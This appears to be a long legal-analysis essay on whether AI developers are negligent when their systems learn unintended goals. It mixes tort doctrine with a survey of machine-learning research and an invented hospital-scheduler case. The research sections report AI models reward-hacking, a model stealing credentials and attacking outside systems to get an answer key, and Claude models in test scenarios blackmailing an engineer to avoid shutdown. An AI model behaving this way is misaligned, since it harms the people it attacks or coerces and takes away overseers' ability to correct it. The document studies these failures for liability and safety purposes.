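# Is Goal Misgeneralization a Foreseeable Risk or an Intervening Cause? Developer Liability for AI Systems That Pursue Unintended Goals

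## Learned goals that differ from intended ones, and what a negligence claim must prove

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning. A developer trains an AI system with correct feedback, the system nonetheless learns a goal other than the intended one, and it then pursues that goal competently in situations where the two come apart. The term dates from 2022, and the first demonstrations used simple computer games. It becomes a legal problem once the same thing happens in a system that schedules operations or moves money. Someone gets hurt and sues the developer, meaning the company that trained the model and released it or put it to use. (Often a different company, the deployer, puts the model to work and decides what it can reach and do.)

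The suit will most likely be for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The developer has two obvious arguments, that it could not have foreseen the harm and that the system acted on its own. The strength of both arguments depends on what went wrong in training and what a claimant must prove.

### How feedback shapes a system

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that an AI model is a very large mathematical function. It turns an input into an output, as when a chatbot answers a question or a scheduling system puts a list of patients in order of treatment. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine which output each input produces, and training adjusts those numbers. Developers of today's large models first train them on much of the text on the internet, then improve them with other methods, including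 reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number (the reward), and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many rounds, the model behaves in ways that score well, although nobody has written that behaviour down as a set of rules.

The scoring rule is usually a stand-in for what people actually want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the standard arrangement in symbols. Training raises the average

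$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r_P(x,y)\,]$$

where x is an input drawn from the training collection D, y is the output that the model π gives to it, and r_P is the stand-in reward. The hope is that the true reward, the one that captures what people want, rises along with it. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, r_P is itself a model that has learned to predict people's preferences.

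This formula allows two kinds of fault. The stand-in r_P can be a poor copy of what people want, or r_P can be good but D too narrow, because the average covers only inputs in D and the model's behavior on other inputs doesn't affect it. Goal misgeneralization is a fault of the second kind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of the parameters may both do well on the training data but behave differently on other data. The scores cannot separate them, so which one training produces depends on the leanings built into the model and the training method ("inductive biases") and partly on luck, such as the parameters' random starting values.

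Developers refine a language model on a chosen set of tasks and knowingly rely on the improvement carrying over to the different tasks that customers bring. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes that carry-over as sometimes fragile and notes that no robust technique exists to ensure it.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the earliest definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent (a system that acts in an environment) has an intended objective R, the reward its developers trained it on. It has misgeneralized its goal if, in an environment unlike the training one, it earns little of that reward because it still acts capably but seems to be optimizing some other reward R′, its "behavioral objective". Their best-known agent learned to run to the end of a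 game level, where the coin had always been, and ran past the coin when the researchers moved it.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" makes "seems to be optimizing" precise by comparing two probabilities of τ, the record of everything the system did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from a device, meaning a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), which means the behaviour looks more like an agent's than a device's.

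Shah and colleagues widened the definition to cover any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning, and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it is not, they count the failure as one of capability. They treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. The definition requires no inner representation of the goal and no "desire" to reach it, so meeting the definition does not show that a system wanted anything, even if a defendant describes the failure that way.

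One of their examples is an invented assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" fitted the training equally well. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant keeps steering her towards a restaurant and even tells her falsely that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. All the training feedback was correct, but it all came from a world without a pandemic. Training always leaves many such conditions unvaried.

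*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially the same definition and adds the practical concern that such agents can perform well in training and evaluation but behave unexpectedly only after release.

### What it is not

Researchers use the terms specification gaming or misspecification when the reward itself is wrong. For example, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers give higher ratings to flattery, a chatbot that flatters them has learned what the ratings rewarded, and the fault lies in the ratings. In goal misgeneralization, the ratings were correct but were consistent with more than one goal.

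In a real product, misspecification and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart, and both can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because training may have included so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. In court this would be a factual dispute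 about training records that the developer holds. The claimant would much rather prove misspecification, since a developer that rewarded the harmful behaviour would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a failure of competence. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned in training to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner deftly around every obstacle and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing. Goal misgeneralization worries people because, unlike the accidents an incompetent system can have, it can involve a system using all its skill to produce the wrong result.

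*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misuse" only for cases where a user deliberately instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a different example, in which a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted the hacking. A misgeneralized goal is one possible cause. The paper adds that the developer could, "at least arguably", have foreseen the possibility, and most of the legal difficulty is in deciding whether that is true.

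### What the claimant must prove

Negligence is part of tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, so it applies to AI companies even without a statute about AI. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who aren't its customers. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay however careful it was. Courts impose strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts hesitate to add others. Product liability, which mixes strict and fault-based rules, may also apply where courts accept that an AI system is a product.

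Legal scholars have mostly opposed using negligence as the main tool for AI liability. Ramakrishnan defends it, with qualifications, arguing that a general and flexible rule suits models that do so many different things. American courts have begun to hear the first tort suits over such models.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements of a negligence claim in US state courts: duty of care, breach of duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate causation, but for a different purpose in each. A harm is foreseeable, roughly, if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk at the time of acting.

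The judge decides **duty**, which is whether the law required the defendant to take care towards someone like the claimant at all. In most states foreseeability is a factor, often the most important one, though states disagree about what the defendant must have been able to foresee. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped it from this stage, in line with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that the Restatement's drafters feared judges were using "no duty" rulings to decide questions of carelessness that belong to the jury. Where foreseeability counts towards duty, a judge can end a case against an AI developer before any jury hears how the company trained its system.

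**Breach** is a failure to take reasonable care, and the jury normally decides whether it occurred. The Restatement's main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced it. These factors restate Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than P × L, the probability of the loss times its size. Zipursky emphasizes the word "foreseeable" in the Restatement's version. P and L are the values a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, even if the true figures turn out to be different. A defendant cannot defend itself by showing that it never thought of the risk, and reasonable care sometimes includes finding out what the risks are.

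**Factual cause** is the simplest element. It depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), requires a "substantial factor", which must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct normally does not qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under the companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant does not avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

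**Proximate cause** then limits which consequences of a careless act the actor is liable for. The Restatement's drafters renamed it "scope of liability". Their final wording, reproduced in For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010), limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The classic illustration is a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The injury would not have happened if the father hadn't handed over the gun, but doing so was careless because the child might fire it, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. The father is therefore not liable in negligence for the foot injury. Zipursky notes that a child dropping a gun is foreseeable, so a test of foreseeability and a test of the risks that made the conduct careless can give different answers, although they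 usually agree. Many courts still ask whether the harm was foreseeable.

An intervening cause is an event or act that follows the defendant's conduct and helps to produce the harm. Most intervening causes don't affect the defendant's liability, but a superseding cause ends it, however careless the defendant was. In California, the defendant remains liable if the later event was foreseeable or if it produced a foreseeable type of injury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant, rather than the plaintiff, must prove that a third party's later misconduct was superseding. Even a crime may not qualify. In a case that the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) reviewed, the lower court had reasoned that deliberate wrongdoing does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks.

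English lawyers call a superseding cause a new intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers how English law treats accidental harm from AI. It was written by a panel of legal experts under a senior judge. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports. The courts will decide whether to follow the panel. If they do, showing that the harm was unforeseeable will help a developer in England, but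 stressing how independently its system acted will help little.

### The hospital example

The following case is invented. It resembles Abungu's opening hypothetical, in which an AI agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list and the patient dies, except that here the reason is known.

A developer trains an agent to schedule emergency treatment and rewards it for treating the most urgent patients first. The reward is correct, because the agent's score rises when it puts the more urgent patient ahead and falls when it doesn't. In the training data, nearly all the urgent patients came by ambulance, and the agent learns to favour ambulance arrivals. This earns almost as much reward as judging urgency would, because the few urgent patients who walked in barely affect the average. The agent also does well in testing on patients from the same sort of hospital.

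The developer then supplies the agent to a hospital where many urgent patients arrive on foot. A man walks in with a heart condition that needs immediate treatment. His readings are in the record, and the agent can use them. It fills every slot and wastes no operating time, but it puts him last, behind ambulance patients who could have waited, and he dies.

This is goal misgeneralization by either definition. The developer did not reward the wrong thing, the agent did not break down, and nobody misused it. Suppose also that prompt treatment would have saved him, which settles factual cause, and that the court accepts that a company selling such a tool owes a duty of care to the patients the tool will rank. The remaining issues are breach, proximate cause and the agent's part in the death.

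Some made-up figures show how foreseeability can decide whether a developer was careless, even when the agent and the death are the same. Suppose a proper trial on walk-in patients would have cost $50,000 and a death is valued at $10 million. If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of a death at one in a hundred, P × L is $100,000, more than the cost of the trial, so skipping it was careless. If the estimate would have been one in a thousand, P × L is $10,000, and skipping the trial was not careless.

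Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. The man's family would take the general approach, arguing that an agent trained on past patients may learn to rely on a feature that merely accompanies urgency, and will then put patients in the wrong order wherever that feature is missing. They would not need to show that anyone could have identified ambulances in advance. A scheduling tool is dangerous because it may make a sick person wait, and the man died while waiting, so they would argue that his death was the very risk of releasing such a system.

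The developer would answer that its reward was correct, its tests went well, and no employee told the agent to prefer ambulances. Patient records contain thousands of features, and the developer would say that no engineer could have predicted which of them the agent would rely on, or that this would matter at the next hospital. The agent had the man's readings and still ranked him last. The developer would ask the court to treat that decision as a superseding cause, arguing that the agent made it and nobody could have foreseen it.

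## How far developers can predict which goal a system will learn

An engineer probably could not have picked out ambulances in advance, as the developer of the hospital scheduler would argue, but might still have predicted something less exact. About five years of experiments give a fair idea of how much engineers can predict.

A developer could predict a system's learned goal at three levels of detail. At the first, it knows that training might produce some unintended goal. At the second, it knows roughly what kind of goal to expect, such as a preference for whatever usually accompanies success. At the third, it knows which goal a particular system will learn and the circumstances in which that goal will cause trouble. There is much less evidence that developers can make the more detailed predictions.

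### Why training can leave the goal open

Suppose the scheduler always compares two patients, one urgent and one not, and scores 1 for putting the urgent patient first and 0 otherwise. One possible scheduler ranks patients by urgency, and another ranks them by whether they arrived by ambulance. With made-up shares, they would score as follows.

| Pair of patients | Share in training | Share at the new hospital | Score of "most urgent first" | Score of "ambulance first" |
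|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent by ambulance, non-urgent on foot | 99% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent on foot, non-urgent by ambulance | 1% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| **Average in training** | | | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Average at the new hospital** | | | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Without the urgent walk-ins, both schedulers would average exactly 1.00 in training, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Which one the network learned would then depend on its inductive biases, chiefly which pattern it learns more easily. "Came by ambulance" is a single entry in the record, while judging urgency means combining several readings, so the network is more likely to learn the shortcut.

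The 1% of urgent walk-ins gives the right goal an advantage of one hundredth of a point. That might be enough for the scheduler to learn to prioritise urgency, or far too little, depending on how much harder urgency is to learn than the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the system to acquire real skill, and some other goal, a proxy, must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. They call these conditions weak because almost every real-world problem needs varied training and complex settings contain many proxies. They expect the proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because the system achieves it more often during training.

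### The early experiments

The best-known test used CoinRun, the game in which the coin stood at the end of the level during training. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A generator varies the layout of the levels, which the designers of the game suite intended to teach skills that carry over to new levels. The agent did learn such skills, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran past it.

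Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin moved in varying shares of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped more.

That figure doesn't transfer to other tasks, so a hospital whose records contain a few urgent walk-ins can't rely on it. In a maze game, the same researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer reliable. This game therefore needed much more variety in training than the first one did.

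Success rates can also hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), describes a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.5%. *CoinRun* suggests that the difference may simply reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since that agent made no effort to reach the coin.

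Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple, loses a point for hitting a monster, and can collect shields, which earn nothing but protect against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are therefore useful. When they ran it for 200 steps, the agent had often destroyed every monster by the later steps, but it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to prevent this.

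Two features of that experiment matter for the hospital. First, the agent learned the wrong preference even though the training data contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since apples always earned a reward and shields never did. Second, the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself when it succeeded in removing the monsters, and no outsider changed the game between training and testing.

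Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Rather than retrain it, they put ten worked examples in its prompt, each showing a conversation in which the computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher did well on sums with one or three unknowns. Given a sum with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked the user "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples were correct, but they were as consistent with a rule of asking at least one question first as with the intended rule of asking only for unknown values.

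These are all goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the feedback was correct and the system remained competent but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers designed most of these cases to go wrong, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. The sphere-following agent is an exception, because another team had built and trained it for its own research without meaning to produce the fault.

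### Unwanted behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Since 2025 much of the research on large language models has dealt with a related problem in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a working model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that this can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those of the examples. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as showing that models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also misbehaved across a broad range of other subjects, which Betley's team named emergent misalignment. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only after that trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have missed it.

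Later work has reproduced the effect at very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of about 27% to 35% for three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports material, each measured over 1,344 answers to questions outside its subject. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9%, but from training data that contained no malicious content, just unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences. The judges and questions differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed, and that a model with a low overall rate can still show a large shift in one behaviour.

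Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code or dangerous advice does not meet the strict definition of goal misgeneralization, because the training examples were bad. The developer taught the model something wrong and was surprised by how far it spread. The results from training on harmless preferences come closer, since nothing in the training was malicious. However, an increase in assorted bad answers is weaker evidence of a learned goal than an agent that reliably runs to the end of the level.

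The same goes for misbehaviour that grows out of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task. In a study published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, training a model to reward-hack in a production setting led to broadly misaligned behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists this result among the known surprises.

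In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's production training tasks that they knew a model could cheat at. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, sometimes after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The root cause is misspecification, because the training rewarded cheating. The spread of cheating beyond the training tasks is a matter of generalization, and ordinary tests barely showed it. The model behaved well when a task had no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have raised the score.

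*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates what may be the nearest thing to goal misgeneralization in a commercial product. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether it came from training meant to improve the models' abilities. They concluded that the main cause was that the safety training, though its feedback was correct, consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included very little of the setting where the blackmail happened, in which the model worked as an agent with tools.

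The parallel with CoinRun is imperfect, because there a specific substitute goal had earned full reward throughout training. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude instead fell back on what its earliest training had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, and it did misbehave more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Shah and colleagues' definition is loose enough to cover Claude's behavior, but only as a borderline case.

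The researchers' attempts to fix the misbehaviour are more useful to a developer than their diagnosis of it. They first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched the best of the larger sets with about one twenty-eighth of the data. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who does this can lose the test as a warning while most of the misbehaviour remains.

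Findings also don't carry over easily from one company's training process to another's. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them as usual toward the values a developer wants. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and they didn't appear in more realistic tests. Both results can be right, since the models and documents differed, but an engineer at either company who relied on the other's results would have predicted wrongly.

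### How exact the predictions are

A developer can safely predict that some unintended goal may appear, because the preconditions are common and the fault has occurred in game agents, in a language model, and arguably in a commercial language model. But Shah and colleagues write that their account doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the wrong one, only that both can happen. They suggest measuring how often a feature that stayed fixed in training causes trouble once it varies. Without that measurement, a developer has little basis for estimating the probability of harm from its own system.

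Predicting the kind of goal is harder but can still be feasible. Langosco and colleagues expected substitute goals to be simple or often rewarded, and their results fit this well. In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent's main task was finding keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to pick up the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Someone who had asked beforehand which step the agent would need repeatedly would have thought of keys.

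Developers who applied the same reasoning to the scheduler would list the single entries in the record that closely track urgency. The list would surely include ambulance arrival, and perhaps the time of arrival and the name of the referring doctor. It would not be nearly enough to predict what the scheduler will learn, but developers could design a test around it.

Recent projects have tried to do better, recording forecasts before looking at the results. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) set over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). For each combination, a forecaster had to give the probability that fine-tuning would make the failure significantly more common. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random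 case where the failure did become significantly more common than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance. Models forecasting their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

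Chen and colleagues then split the problem up. An AI auditor searches the training data and rates how coherently and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines those ratings with how common the failure generally is and how prone the model was to it beforehand. This reached an AUROC of 0.80 on models more capable than any it had been fitted to, and on new data as well. The method is a real advance, but it can only predict a failure that someone has already named. It has been tested only on multiple-choice questions and on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, with reinforcement learning left for future work.

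Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to raise each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other traits changed. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast these side effects without seeing any results. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the actual changes, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Results from the same fine-tuning on other models predicted the changes much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

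Some of the side effects are counterintuitive. Fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative made it much more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring toward users, whereas human psychology would suggest the opposite. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so any single result could change if the run were repeated, but they report this effect in all three models.

The forecasters in both projects were AI systems, so the scores don't directly measure how well a human expert would have done. But Hunter and colleagues write that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalize, and they conclude that generalization remains hard to predict.

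Developers are worst at predicting exactly which goal a system will learn and when. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour more than shape. Nothing in the training levels favoured colour, so a developer would have had to run the experiment to find out which feature the agent would follow.

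Even the description "runs to the end of the level" was too simple. The CoinRun agent has two parts, one that chooses moves and one that estimates how much reward lies ahead. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, while the part that estimates reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. However, the agents misbehaved in the same way when training started from different random values, so a developer that has seen the fault once has good reason to expect it again.

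The best numerical predictions so far rely on exactly that kind of repetition. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. They found a regular relation,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

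where the two p's are the rates of unsafe answers in the other subject and in the trained one. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Say α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, which are invented values. A model that gives unsafe answers half the time in the trained subject should then do so about 31% of the time in the other one, and at 84% in the trained subject the figure rises to about 62%.

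For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one such line accounted for 97% of the variation across the models and training settings. Once a developer has measured the line on earlier models, it can estimate the spread in the next model from a single measurement. The estimates are worse for a model that wasn't used to fit the line, with a median R² (the share of variation the line explains) of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. For one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

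The same work suggests a partial remedy, which is to update only the last three layers of the network during fine-tuning. This lowered the slope for unsafe advice, so the model still learned the trained behaviour but generalised it less. It made no difference to sycophancy. Common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope.

Someone who uses this method already knows which behaviour to look for and where. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) is more ambitious and tries to predict hidden changes from the training data before any training. On one task, its method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23% of the time, and the actual rate after training was 63%. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings had predicted zero. The method therefore got the direction right but badly underestimated the size. It also takes fairly little computing time, about 450 seconds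 on one model compared with about 2,500 for the fine-tuning.

Developers are still looking for better tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models has turned towards present-day safety work. The reasons include Anthropic's growing need for interpretability methods, both to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs.

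### Tests that would have caught the hospital scheduler

A developer can find the fault without predicting exactly which goal the system will learn. A test can expose a wrong goal that nobody foresaw, as long as it puts the system in a situation where pursuing that goal leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended one.

The easiest check uses records the developer already has. In the table above, "ambulance first" scores 0.99 overall and zero on urgent patients who came on foot. Scoring that group separately would have shown the problem at once, just as comparing 59% with the right baseline showed it in CoinRun. But someone has to think of splitting the results by how patients arrived, and with only a handful of urgent walk-ins in the data, a few bad rankings might look like noise.

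The developer could also have changed a patient's arrival entry from "ambulance" to "on foot", left every medical reading the same, and checked whether the patient dropped down the list. Software can repeat this test for each entry, so nobody needs to suspect ambulances in particular. This largely answers the developer's point about the thousands of features in a patient's record. The test would have caught a scheduler that relied on the arrival entry itself, but it could have missed one that relied on something else common to ambulance arrivals, such as a set of readings taken by paramedics on the way in, because those readings would still be in the record.

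Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and referring a case to a human when they disagree. For the scheduler, this could mean training five versions from different random starting values. If one had learned to prioritize urgency and the others ambulance arrivals, they would have disagreed about the man with the heart condition, and a human would have reviewed his case. But Langosco and colleagues' agents made the same mistake whatever their starting values, and five schedulers with the same inductive biases might all have put him last. Shah and colleagues also worry that a system that needs unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful, which is a serious drawback in an emergency department.

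Developers can also change the training, and in this case adding more urgent walk-ins would probably have worked. But as Shah and colleagues point out, it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that reduces the need to do so. An automated adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned, which tend to be the levels where the wrong goal fails. In a maze game with cheese in the corner, agents trained this way learned the right goal even when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals. Agents trained with ordinary random sampling at that percentage still learned the wrong one.

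That 1% happens to match the invented share of urgent walk-ins in the table, so a scheduler's training data would have repeatedly included those patients even if nobody had listed "arrival on foot" as a risk. This training would not help with a kind of patient who never appears in the data, and a hospital's records are very different from a maze game.

A developer who repairs a fault also needs to run a new test. If the developer had found the ambulance fault, added walk-ins to the training data and run the same check again, a pass would show that the scheduler no longer favours ambulances, but it might now favour patients with a referral letter. Kutasov and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because training aimed at one test improved results on that test but not on the separate audits.

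The problem is worse for general-purpose models because nobody can list the settings in which customers will use them. In its assessment of several 2026 incidents in which its models got into outside systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find before release.

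A scheduler has a narrower job, and its most informative test is fairly ordinary. The developer could have run it at the new hospital for a few weeks without letting it decide anything, while doctors still set the order and someone compared the two lists. The comparison would have shown the scheduler putting urgent walk-in patients near the bottom when doctors put them near the top, even if nobody had guessed the reason beforehand. The trial would still have missed rare conditions that didn't come up in those weeks, and any later changes, such as an ambulance strike that brought nearly every patient in on foot. To catch those, someone would have to keep comparing the lists after the scheduler took over, when its mistakes could already hurt patients.

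## How precisely the harm must have been foreseeable

In court, the developer of the hospital scheduler will stress that nobody could have guessed why it would rank urgent walk-in patients so low. How much this argument helps depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. Anyone could foresee that a scheduling agent might keep a sick patient waiting too long, but hardly anyone would have foreseen that it would do so by ranking patients who arrived by ambulance first.

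An Iowa case about a trampoline shows that whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how it is described. A couple took their trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in the yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a pastor who swerved to avoid it lost control and rolled his car. The trial judge ruled, in a passage reproduced on the legal website Justia, that a wind carrying the trampoline from the yard into the road was not a foreseeable result of leaving it there.

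In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009), the Iowa Supreme Court sent the case back for trial and adopted the "risk standard" in section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under this rule, the father in the loaded-gun example is not liable, because liability is limited to the risks that made the conduct careless. The court also adopted the Restatement's procedure for judges who must decide this question before trial. The judge first considers all the harms that a jury could treat as a reason for calling the conduct careless, then checks whether a reasonable jury could place the plaintiff's harm among them. Leaving loose trampoline parts near a road is careless, if at all, because they may end up in a driver's way. A jury could therefore include the pastor's crash among those harms without believing that anyone should have predicted that particular storm.

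Garmisa (2021) reports that the Restatement calls the older label, "proximate causation", a "poor one". Hecht explains that jurors may take "proximate cause" to mean a single cause, the one nearest to the harm in time or place. In the hospital example, that would be the agent's ranking, so the label alone could help the developer.

### Type, manner and extent

Courts that ask directly whether the harm was foreseeable generally require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not exactly how it would happen or how serious it would be. In a 1983 decision that Abungu cites, a Connecticut court asked whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

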